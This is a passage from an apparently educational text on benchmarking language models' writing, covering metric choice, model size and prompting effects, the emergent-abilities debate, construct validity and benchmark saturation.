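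Removing one task at a time and recalculating the average, as with CoQA above, is an easy way to check for this. Another option is to rank the models on each task and combine the ranks, which stops one task with widely spread scores from dominating. On GLGE-Easy, ProphetNet beats BART on five of the eight tasks, and on four of the seven that remain without CoQA. But ranks don't reflect the size of a lead, so ProphetNet's advantage of 0.1 on CNN/DailyMail counts as much as its advantage of 4.4 on CoQA.

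Readers who know what they need can also set their own weights. When Longjohn and colleagues tried different weights on an image recognition benchmark with 16 models, they found that a model with a poor overall rank could be the best for certain types of task. In a milder case, ProphetNet has a higher average than BART on GLGE-Easy, but BART scores higher on PersonaChat, 24.8 to 23.6. A developer building a chatbot with a fixed personality should give PersonaChat most of the weight.

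## Comparing models by kind and by size

GLGE's comparison of BART and ProphetNet is fairly well controlled, because Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same examples and scored the outputs with the same software. Many comparisons are less controlled because they compare a fine-tuned model with a prompted one, or use scores from different papers. Differences in set-up can then affect the scores as much as differences between the models.

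### What to hold fixed

Training on the task usually matters most. A fine-tuned model has learned the usual length and style of the references from thousands of examples, while a prompted model has to guess them. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Capabilities for Conditional Generation* (Maynez, Agrawal and Gehrmann, 2023) points out that reference-based metrics favour the model that writes like the references. The two kinds of model have also become less distinct, because many developers now train their models on large collections of instructions, which may include tasks much like the benchmark's.

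Prompts need to match too. Maynez and colleagues used very plain prompts, "Summarize the following article:" for summaries and "Verbalize:" for data-to-text, and picked the worked example at random. A prompt that a team has refined for one model may not suit another. They warn that other prompts or examples could have changed their results a lot, but did not measure by how much.

Brittlebench found that altering the text of existing tests lowered models' accuracy by up to 12%. Ye and colleagues report that BIG-bench scores typically jump when a model gets one worked example instead of none, then rise more steadily with further examples.

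A prompt can also help large models but not small ones. In results collected in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, asking a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Using such a prompt therefore widens the measured gap between large and small models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends testing with and without examples in the prompt and treating the prompting method as part of the result.

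Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's word probabilities into text. Maynez and colleagues used beam search for some fine-tuned models, keeping the four most probable partial outputs at each step. For others, including Google's PaLM, they drew each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the ten most likely, because beam search was hard to run on models that large. Random choices probably reduce overlap with a reference text, so the study may underrate PaLM a little.

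Output length strongly affects overlap metrics. Suppose a reference has 20 words, and a system writes 20 words of which 12 match. Precision, recall and F-score are all 0.6. If the system then adds 30 words with no further matches, precision falls to 12/50 and the F-score to 0.34, although the first 20 words are unchanged. In the experiments by Maynez and colleagues, prompted outputs were on average two to three times as long as the references, even after trimming, while fine-tuned outputs were about 80% as long.

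Scores from GEM's first results and the 2023 study are not always comparable, even when the metric has the same name. Both report BLEURT, but they use different trained versions of it. The standard ROUGE software prepares text using English rules, so Maynez and colleagues split text in other languages into word pieces before scoring it.

### Pretraining and size on GLGE and GEM

The widest gap on GLGE is between pretrained models and models that learned only from each task's own training data. Liu and colleagues put it at about 15 points at all three levels of difficulty:

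| Model | Pretraining text | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 20.0 | 18.1 | 12.6 |
| Transformer | None | 21.9 | 19.5 | 14.4 |
| MASS-base | 16 GB | 33.6 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
| ProphetNet-base | 16 GB | 33.8 | 32.6 | 28.0 |
| MASS-middle | 16 GB | 34.3 | 33.6 | 29.1 |
| BART-large | 160 GB | 35.8 | 35.3 | 31.0 |
| ProphetNet-large | 160 GB | 36.5 | 35.5 | 30.5 |

Size explains little of this gap. MASS-middle and the Transformer have the same number and width of layers, yet MASS-middle scores 12.4 points higher on GLGE-Easy. MASS-base, which has narrower layers but the same pretraining text, is only 0.7 points behind MASS-middle. ProphetNet-large leads ProphetNet-base by more, but it was also pretrained on ten times as much text, so comparing the two is a poor test of the effect of size.

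The benefit of pretraining varies a lot by task. CoQA, whose very short answers also decided the ranking at the top, accounts for about half of the overall gap between the Transformer and ProphetNet-large. Without it, the gap shrinks from 14.6 points to 8.5. The gap is only 2.2 points on Gigaword headlines, which have 3.8 million training examples, but 17.9 on SQuAD questions, which have about 76,000. Pretraining probably matters less when a task has plenty of its own training text, although PersonaChat, with 122,000 examples and a gap of 5.4, doesn't fit this pattern.

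Liu and colleagues also counted the different word pairs in each model's outputs and compared the counts with those for the human-written references. On five tasks, including dialogue, the models without pretraining produced much less varied text than the pretrained models and tended to use stock phrases. On XSum, MSQG and PersonaChat, the pretrained models' text was still much less varied than the references.

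GEM's first results give a better view of size, because Gehrmann and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 in four sizes. These are scores on the validation sets:

| Dataset and metric | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG English, BLEU | 60.2 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 |
| WebNLG Russian, BLEU | 41.1 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| MLSum Spanish, ROUGE-1 | 28.1 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 33.1 |
| WikiLingua, Turkish to English, ROUGE-1 | 29.4 | 32.5 | 36.2 | 41.5 |
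| WikiLingua, Vietnamese to English, ROUGE-1 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 29.9 | 35.5 |

In English data-to-text, the gains stop at the third model size. Summarising a Turkish or Vietnamese article in English is harder, and the biggest gain comes between the last two sizes, which are also the furthest apart.

The levelling off on WebNLG may be due to the validation set, which also did not reveal large differences between the four model sizes in the later challenge-set experiment. The smallest model's validation score was about five points higher in that experiment than in GEM's first results, probably because of differences in training or in the examples used. This difference is nearly as large as the entire gain from the smallest model to the largest in the table.

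A low score in a table of this kind may not reflect a weakness in the model. On German news summaries, all four sizes of mT5 scored about 12 on ROUGE-1, while mBART, another multilingual model, scored 43.8. But when Maynez and colleagues fine-tuned a larger mT5 on the same dataset, it scored 43.3 on their version of ROUGE, similar to competing models. GEM's low scores are therefore probably due to a fault in training or scoring rather than a weakness of mT5 in German.

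### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Maynez and colleagues compared prompted and fine-tuned models directly, testing eight models on 27 summarisation and data-to-text tasks from GEM's collection. Prompted models got one worked example. Some of the results, with ROUGE-L for English and a word-piece version for the other languages, are:

| Task | PaLM 8B, prompted | PaLM 540B, prompted | PaLM 8B, fine-tuned | PaLM 540B, fine-tuned | mT5 11B, fine-tuned |
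|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 37.7 | 46.6 | 52.9 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| WebNLG English | 45.3 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 58.0 | 47.7 |
| ToTTo | 40.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| XSum | 19.9 | 28.6 | 31.4 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| XL-Sum English | 16.8 | 22.7 | 34.6 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| XL-Sum Swahili | 16.7 | 24.5 | 32.7 | 36.4 | 40.7 |
| XL-Sum Telugu | 6.5 | 7.7 | 20.5 | 30.0 | 33.5 |

By this measure, training on the task improves scores more than size does. The fine-tuned PaLM with 8 billion parameters beat the prompted one with 540 billion on nearly every task. Size raised the scores of prompted models on the English tasks by 6 to 11 points. Among fine-tuned models, size made almost no difference on data-to-text but still helped with summaries.

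The language of the pretraining text mattered too. About 90% of PaLM's pretraining text was English, while mT5 was trained on text in 101 languages. On 10 of the 14 non-English summarisation tasks, mT5 beat every other model, including a PaLM model 49 times its size. PaLM did better at writing English summaries of articles in other languages, so it was apparently weaker at writing those languages than at reading them.

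Not every prompted model scored well. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, scored 7.1 on E2E, far below the smallest PaLM. Maynez and colleagues noticed that models often failed to follow the prompt's format and kept writing until they reached the maximum length. That could explain much of LaMDA's low score, but ROUGE alone doesn't show whether its descriptions were wrong or just far too long.

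The same doubt applies to the whole gap between prompted and fine-tuned models, part of which comes from differences in output length and style. Maynez and colleagues advise against using overlap metrics to compare prompted models without correcting for length, and call human evaluation "vital" for comparing prompted models with fine-tuned ones. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that model outputs were comparable in quality to the references on many tasks, so distance from a reference is not a reliable sign of poor writing.

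In GEM's 2024 shared task, the prompted Mixtral system that people rated highest in English had the lowest BLEU score on one set of inputs, while a fine-tuned Mistral 7B had the highest. Mixtral is the larger model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of prompting, but it does show that a system can score much lower on an overlap metric and still produce text that people rate higher.

The best recent evidence on size is the 2026 experiment by Kochelka and colleagues. The smallest prompted models were nearly as faithful to the facts as the largest in English but far worse in Upper Sorbian. A small model may therefore be good enough for short English descriptions but useless for the same job in a language with little training text.

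Comparisons like these can often be made with few test examples. Maynez and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of test examples and checked whether a statistical test could separate each of 45 pairs of models. For most datasets, 500 examples gave a stable ranking, and for some 100 were enough. They recommend spending a fixed budget on more tasks instead of more examples per task. If each of two tasks has an independent 10% chance of giving the wrong ranking, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But 18% of the time exactly one will be wrong, and the tester won't be able to tell which of the two conflicting rankings is right.

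### BIG-bench scores and model size

For *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues classified 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of the curve from small models to large ones. Counting the entries in their lists gives:

| Pattern | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rose smoothly with size | 58 | Hindi question answering, rephrasing, "gem" |
| Scores stayed near chance, then rose well above it | 67 | Word unscrambling, irony identification, proverbs |
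| No model did better than chance | 45 | Sudoku, finding a checkmate, "topical chat" |
| Anything else | 40 | Tasks with too few examples, or no link between size and score |

In the last group are five tasks on which larger models did worse, four of them apparently about social bias.

Scores on some tasks rise suddenly as models get larger. On an arithmetic task with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Of the 67 tasks with a sudden rise, 42 showed it only in PaLM, the newest and largest family in the comparison.

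Factors other than size also affect whether a model does better than chance. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters did so, although GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that the difference came from PaLM's better training data, which had more code and more languages, or from its design. A threshold of 62 billion parameters therefore applies only to the PaLM models of that time.

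The best 2022 model beat the average human rater on most tasks but never beat the best rater. That comparison is now out of date, and it never showed much about writing. Scores on the two task collections most obviously connected to writing, "gem" and "rephrase", improved smoothly with model size. Wei and colleagues left a third, "few-shot nlg", unclassified because they didn't know why its BLEURT scores were negative. BLEURT has no natural zero, so there may have been nothing wrong with the task.

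### The dispute over sudden gains

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Such abilities matter for forecasting because nobody could have predicted them by extending the curve for smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, trace most of the reported cases to all-or-nothing metrics. Take an answer that is five tokens long. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The table also shows an answer of 20 tokens, for which the probability is p²⁰:

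| Accuracy per token | Average tokens correct, out of 5 | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The second column rises steadily. Exact match on five tokens starts near zero and then rises sharply, although the model has not changed suddenly. With 20 tokens, the rise comes later. Real tokens are not independent, since one mistake often leads to another, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact formula. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was right, larger models improved gradually, according to Quanta Magazine.

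Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. For six BIG-bench tasks with sudden gains, they measured cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss fell with model size, even among small models whose scores were near chance. All-or-nothing scoring had therefore hidden progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue.

They also had evidence that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every sudden gain. Three generative tasks showed the jump under every metric that BIG-bench supplied, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give partial credit. Sudden gains also occurred in multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get entirely right. On three of those, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as models grew, and separated only at a certain size. Accuracy depends on that separation,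 so it can rise late even when the loss changes earlier.

The number of sudden gains found under all-or-nothing metrics is weak evidence that the metrics cause them. Most of BIG-bench's reasonably sized tasks use multiple choice or exact match, so most sudden gains would appear under those metrics even if the metrics had nothing to do with them. The addition problems provide much better evidence, because the jump disappears when the metric is changed.

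The most direct reply came from Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted scores against pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, instead of against size. They tested models at intermediate points in training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, using accuracy and two continuous measures. One was the probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score:

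Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, yᵢⱼ is 1 if option j is the right answer to question i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives that option. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.75. A model that gives the right option 85% and each of the others 5% scores 0.03.

All three measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. Du and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics don't remove the tipping point, and propose defining emergence by loss instead of size. All-or-nothing scoring can't easily explain their result on these exams. But the result doesn't restore the original claim about size, because a small model trained for a long time can have the same loss as a large one trained briefly.

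The two sides also disagree about what counts as a sudden gain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues object to calling a gain unpredictable when another metric predicts it, not to all-or-nothing metrics as such. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent in that case. The distinction may not matter to users. A booking system is useless if it gets only four digits of a five-digit reference number right, and it suddenly becomes useful when it gets all five right.

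*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. There is evidence that exact-match scoring creates or exaggerates some jumps, but that others remain when the metric changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests further checks, such as separating easy questions from hard ones and looking for a new mechanism inside the model. Metrics for writing tasks usually give partial credit, so an artificial jump is less likely. The smooth rise on "gem" is consistent with this, but one collection of tasks isn't enough to confirm it.

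### Predicting scores from other scores

If abilities really appeared without warning, past results would be a poor guide to them. Ye and colleagues tested this with their 56,000 BIG-bench results. They trained several prediction methods on some of the results and asked for the others, given only the model family, its size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. They judged the predictions by R²:

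R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(ȳ − y)²

Here y is a real score, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the real scores. Perfect predictions give 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

A small neural network reached 0.95 when the researchers left out results at random, with a typical error of 5 points on a scale of 100. A much simpler method, which adds a number for how good the model is to a number for how easy the task is, reached 0.71. The network still reached 0.86 when the researchers removed every combination of certain model families with certain tasks.

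Tasks with sudden gains were barely harder to predict than the rest, at 0.94 against 0.95. One of them, modified arithmetic, was among the five most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues think the network had learned about the jump from the results of other models, or of the same model with a different number of examples. A jump that doesn't appear in a family's smaller models can thus be easy to predict once another family has made it.

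Prediction was much worse for a model larger than the others in its family:

| Results left out | R² | R² after adding a tenth of those results to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts with three examples | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The largest GPT-3 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| The largest PaLM | 0.15 | 0.68 |

The network's typical error for the largest PaLM was 27 points. PaLM was the first family to succeed on 42 tasks, so the network could learn less about it from earlier families. In a separate test on unseen pairs of model family and task, overestimates were a common error, and the network sometimes predicted sudden gains that did not occur.

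Past scores are therefore good for filling gaps in a table of existing models, but much less reliable for forecasting how larger models will perform, which BIG-bench's organisers had hoped to do. The last column of the table suggests that a developer could run a new model on a tenth of the experiments and predict the rest. Because those predictions have an R² of 0.68, the developer would still need to measure any score that matters to a decision.

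## Checking what a score is evidence of

A learner driver who gets full marks on the written theory test probably knows the rules of the road. The score is poor evidence that the learner can drive, because someone could get it without sitting in a car. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure. The theory test has high construct validity as a test of road rules but low validity as a test of driving.

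The practice of checking what a score is evidence of comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as openness to experience. "Reasoning" and "writing ability" can't be observed directly either. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

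### From a score to a claim

Suppose a developer's model ranks first on GLGE, and the developer concludes that it has strong general writing ability. That conclusion assumes that the metrics reflect output quality, that the test items represent each task, that each task represents an ability, and that the tasks together represent general writing ability.

#### The metric and the quality of the outputs

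A metric can score the worse text higher, as ROUGE did with the false description of The Mill. It can also penalise something irrelevant. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a structured format such as JSON for at least some answers, and a model with the right answer may be marked wrong because of a missing bracket.

A reader can check whether anyone has compared the metric with human ratings on the same kind of text. Reading a few of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs also helps. If the low-scoring ones are good, the metric is measuring something other than quality.

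#### The test items and the task

Test items are a sample of all the items a test could have included, and the sample may be lopsided. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle harder numbers. Dong and colleagues describe a similar risk in reading tests. If question writers get no guidance, most of their questions may begin with "who", and the test then mainly measures how well a model finds names.

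Readers can look up where the items came from, who chose them and what is missing. In 12% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review, all the items came from data that was easy to get. The number of items matters too, because a small sample can favour one model by luck. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

#### The task and the ability

A high score is evidence of an ability only if there is no easier way to get the score than by having that ability. Saxon and colleagues point out that a scholar and an answer key would both get 100% on an exam.

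In one test that Dong and colleagues describe, a system reads a short story and picks the more sensible of two endings. Researchers found that a system could choose correctly 72.4% of the time without seeing the story, when guessing would give 50%. The wrong endings tended to use negative words, and the right ones were more enthusiastic. A tester could also withhold the input that a summarisation task is supposed to depend on, by giving the model only the first sentence of each article. If the score barely falls, the original score is weak evidence that the model can condense a whole article.

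A task may also need several abilities at once. GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, requires reading, logic and arithmetic. A low score doesn't show which of these a model lacks, but reading through its mistakes often does.

Another check is to compare two tests of the same ability. LUGE, a collection of Chinese datasets, has two for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Dong and colleagues found two systems that ranked in opposite orders on these datasets. The systems may have been so close that chance decided the order, or each may have suited a different kind of sentence. Either way, neither result alone could show which system was better at recognising sentiment in general.

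#### The tasks together and general ability

Even if every task is sound, the collection may leave out important kinds of writing or give one task too much influence. GLGE has no stories, letters or reports, and scores on CoQA, where answers are very short, largely decide which model ranks first. A reader can check for these problems by listing what is missing and recalculating the average without each task in turn. These checks don't show whether the tasks have any ability in common, which requires statistical analysis.

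### Looking for abilities in benchmark results

If two tasks measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. Scores on the two tasks should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities, which is called discriminant validity. If summarisation scores correlated as strongly with arithmetic scores as with headline-writing scores, there would be little reason to speak of a separate writing ability.

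Factor analysis applies this idea to many tasks at once. It looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why scores rise and fall together:

Score on a task = (loading₁ × factor₁) + (loading₂ × factor₂) + … + error

Each model has a value for each factor, and each task has loadings, which show how strongly its scores depend on each factor. The error covers anything peculiar to one task, such as confusing instructions. Researchers name the factors themselves by looking at which tasks have high loadings on each one.

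#### The earlier studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to try this with language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the results of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. XSum, the news summarisation dataset, belonged mainly to comprehension, along with several question-answering tasks.

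No separate writing factor appeared, but this is weak evidence against a writing ability, because a factor is unlikely to emerge unless several tasks in the collection depend on it. Burnell and colleagues warn that factor analysis results depend on the tasks included. Their sample of models was also small, and the three factors fitted the data less well than social scientists normally require.

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they first tried to sort the tests by categories from research on human intelligence, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They then found one factor, which they called "artificial general ability", that affected every test and explained about 66% of the variation in scores.

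#### Why one factor need not be one ability

If a school gave tests of running, vocabulary and arithmetic to all its pupils, from age five to fifteen, scores on all three would rise with age. A factor analysis would find one strong factor, which would mostly reflect age. Among ten-year-olds alone, fast runners might have no better vocabulary than slow ones.

Model size could have the same effect. A model with 70 billion parameters will usually beat one with 1 billion at summarising, arithmetic and translation, even if those tasks draw on different abilities. Training data could also have this effect, because a developer who collects more and cleaner text on every subject will improve scores on unrelated tasks at the same time. And if a leaderboard contains hundreds of slightly altered copies of one model, the copies will tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, whatever those tasks measure.

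#### Taking model size into account

Kearns, a co-author of the 2025 review, tested the explanation based on size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from 2025. The data came from the same leaderboard and covered 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The analysis had four main steps:

1. Measure how closely the scores on each pair of tasks agree.
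2. Repeat this after subtracting the score that a model's size would predict.
3. Run the factor analysis with and without model size, and with two assumptions about how scores rise with ability: in a straight line, or along an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%.
4. Use the resulting factors to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis.

The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. Similar tasks were more strongly correlated. Two that involve recalling details from a list had a correlation of 0.93, while a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars had a correlation of only 0.11. After the adjustment for size, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remains.

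Kearns's simplest factor analysis assumed linear relationships and left out model size. In it, one factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size accounted for nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns included size and allowed for nonlinear relationships, the largest factor explained only 41% and the next explained 36%. Kearns concludes that the single general factor was a stand-in for size.

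The study's own results cast doubt on that conclusion. When the analysis included the curve but not size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37%, almost the same as when it included both. The change of curve, rather than the information about size, therefore seems to have split the dominant factor. This still weakens the case for treating that factor as a discovery about models, because it largely disappears when the analyst makes a different but reasonable assumption about how scores rise.

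The prediction test was also inconclusive. Kearns's factors had a lower average error than a rival method on tasks left out of the analysis (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19. But the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

There are other reasons for caution. Kearns kept almost every model with complete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac had cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. All 19 tasks were multiple choice, so the study can't show whether writing is a separate ability. To find out, researchers would need trusted scores for many models on several kinds of writing.

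A single scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can track progress well even if it combines several abilities that happen to improve together. But a model's score on such a scale is weak evidence of how well it will do on a task unlike those used to build the scale.

### Can any collection stand for general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* argues that no benchmark can measure general ability. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. A museum has limited space, so somebody has to decide what goes in it. A benchmark also has a limited number of tasks, and they tend to be those for which researchers already have data. GLUE, for example, combined existing datasets instead of starting from an account of what language understanding involves.

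Nobody has a list of everything people might ask a language model to do, so there is no way to tell whether any 200 tasks are a fair sample of it, though a limited collection could be, as a good poll is. The paper accepts that benchmarks are useful for well-defined problems but objects to presenting them as measures of general ability.

Saxon and colleagues want tests built from the rules of a particular job. They cite a chatbot that promised an Air Canada customer a bereavement discount the airline didn't offer. A Canadian court made the airline pay. They presume the chatbot used a GPT model, and doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted the mistake.

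They suggest catching such mistakes beforehand by having another language model play difficult customers, such as a panicked traveller or someone trying to get a discount. A program checks each reply against the rules. The conversations are new each time, so the model being tested can't memorise them.

For written replies, the last step is harder than it sounds because a chatbot can promise a discount in hundreds of ways. A program can easily check a price or a reference number, but recognising all those promises takes a person or a model judge. The method would still suit many small writing jobs. For example, a tourist board could require every restaurant description to include the price, food and area and nothing else, then test models on new restaurants each month.

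Supporters of broad collections can reply that a purpose-built test catches only the failures its designers thought of. Researchers using BIG-bench found five tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, and a company testing its own chatbot would probably never have tried those tasks. People also use the same model for thousands of jobs, and its developer can't write rules for each. Saxon and colleagues agree that the need to assess models broadly is legitimate.

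*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that would be hard to anticipate. The benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four that test the same skill with small changes. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of 18 leading models failed the same prompt at least once. Models answered that prompt wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three prompts had 11 wrong answers in total.

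A broad collection of tasks is useful for finding unexpected results, but someone choosing a model for a particular job will usually learn more from a small test of that job.

### Success on one try and success every time

Most benchmarks run a model once on each item, so they show how often it succeeds but not whether it would succeed again. Kelly and colleagues ran every model six times on each prompt. If c of the six answers are correct, they calculate:

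- Chance that one answer is correct = c / 6
- Chance that four different answers, picked at random from the six, are all correct = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that answers correctly five times out of six has an 83% chance of being correct on one try. The chance that four answers chosen at random from the six are all correct is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct.

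| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Models with similar scores on one try can have very different scores on 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by about 4 points in the first column and 19 in the second.

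Two models with the same one-try accuracy can differ in consistency, because consistency also depends on how errors are spread across prompts. Suppose one model always gets the same nine prompts out of ten right and always fails the tenth, while another has a 90% chance on every prompt. Both score 90% on one try. If each prompt is tried four times, the first model gets all four answers right on 90% of prompts, and the second on only about 66%. The first is also easier to use safely, since its owner can find out which prompts to avoid. GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to the first model. If its errors were spread evenly at random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time.

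These figures probably exaggerate how unreliable models are on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development. The human comparison is also limited, because people answered each original prompt only once. They got 91% right, but how often they would get 16 in a row is unknown. The benchmark has little to do with writing, since the answers are short and 73% of the wrong ones came from misreading an image.

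The method would still be useful for writing. A good system may word a description differently each time, so consistency has to mean that every output meets a minimum standard, such as having no factual errors, rather than that the text is identical. If a system's descriptions are correct 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a web page with 20 of them has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. At 99%, the chance is 82%. An average quality score could easily hide that difference.

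### A checklist for one claim

Suppose a company announces that model A writes better than model B. Its evidence is that A averaged 31 on ROUGE-L and B averaged 29 when both summarised the same 500 BBC news articles.

| Question | Applied to the company's claim |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | "Writes better" could mean more accurately, more clearly or with more variety. The company needs to say which. |
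| Does the metric reflect that quality? | ROUGE-L rewards shared words in the same order. People should also compare a sample of the summaries without knowing which model wrote them. |
| Do the items represent the task? | All the articles are BBC news. The result may differ for legal documents or emails. |
| Could something else explain the score? | Model A may have seen the articles in training, or may simply write summaries closer in length to the references. |
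| Do other tests agree? | Model A should also lead on a second summarisation dataset. A claim about writing in general needs letters, reports and stories too. |
| Could the lead be luck? | The company should give a confidence interval for the difference between the two averages. |
| Does the model do well every time? | Run both models several times on each article, and count the articles for which any summary contains a factual error. |

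The company could fairly say that model A summarises BBC news more accurately than model B if human raters found fewer errors in A's summaries, the difference was too large to be luck, and A also made fewer errors over repeated runs.

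## Keeping a benchmark useful as models improve

Even a benchmark that measures the right thing stops being informative once it is saturated, meaning that the leading models all score about as high as possible and the differences between them are mostly luck. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that tests intended to challenge models for years now saturate in months. BIG-bench was created partly because earlier benchmarks were short-lived, yet the leading models had mastered most of its hardest tasks about two years after researchers singled those tasks out.

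### BIG-Bench Hard

Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) assembled BBH for *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. They filtered BIG-bench's tasks by size, format and human baseline, then dropped every task on which a model had beaten the average human rater. This left 23 tasks, most with 250 questions.

Models had attempted the 23 BBH tasks by answering straight away. Suzgun and colleagues instead used prompts with three worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, which led the model to write out its own reasoning before answering. With these prompts, OpenAI's Codex, a model trained heavily on computer code, beat the average rater on 17 of the tasks. Part of BBH's difficulty had therefore come from the prompting method.

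*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* gives a reason not to treat that jump as proof of sound reasoning. It tested Codex with worked examples rewritten so that the steps made no sense but the final answers were still right. In one, the steps went from "tomorrow is 11/12/2019" to "today is 11/12/2018". Codex did almost as well with these as with logical examples, and better than with no reasoning. The original examples for at least three tasks also contained errors, including the claim that −61 × −3 is 123. The experiment covered only one model, now long out of date, but it suggests that the examples worked partly just by getting the model to write out steps.

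Scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) kept rising. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 93.1%, tops the BBH table on Codesota, a site that tracks benchmark results.

Kazemi and colleagues, who built the replacement, found that some of BBH's questions were easier than they looked. Guessing on the eight tasks with two possible answers adds about 17 points out of 100 to the average over all 23 tasks. Other tasks had shortcuts. In one, the model names the shape that a series of commands draws. Three line commands always meant a triangle, so the model could count commands instead of working out where each line went. The inputs were also short, at about 700 characters (roughly 120 words), so BBH couldn't show whether a model can find what matters in a long document.

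Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are tested and how. BBH, for example, can still be hard for weaker models. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), which describes an AI agent that writes new skills directly into a model's weights, used six BBH subtasks in November 2026 to test a Qwen model and a Gemma model. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first. The six subtasks are worth 25 points of the overall rescaled score, of which Qwen earned 3.6 and Gemma 2.5, so both did only slightly better than guessing.

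### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

For BBEH, Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill, such as following a long chain of deductions or learning a new rule from examples. They tried each new task on two reference models from Google's Gemini family and kept raising the difficulty until both scored below 70%.

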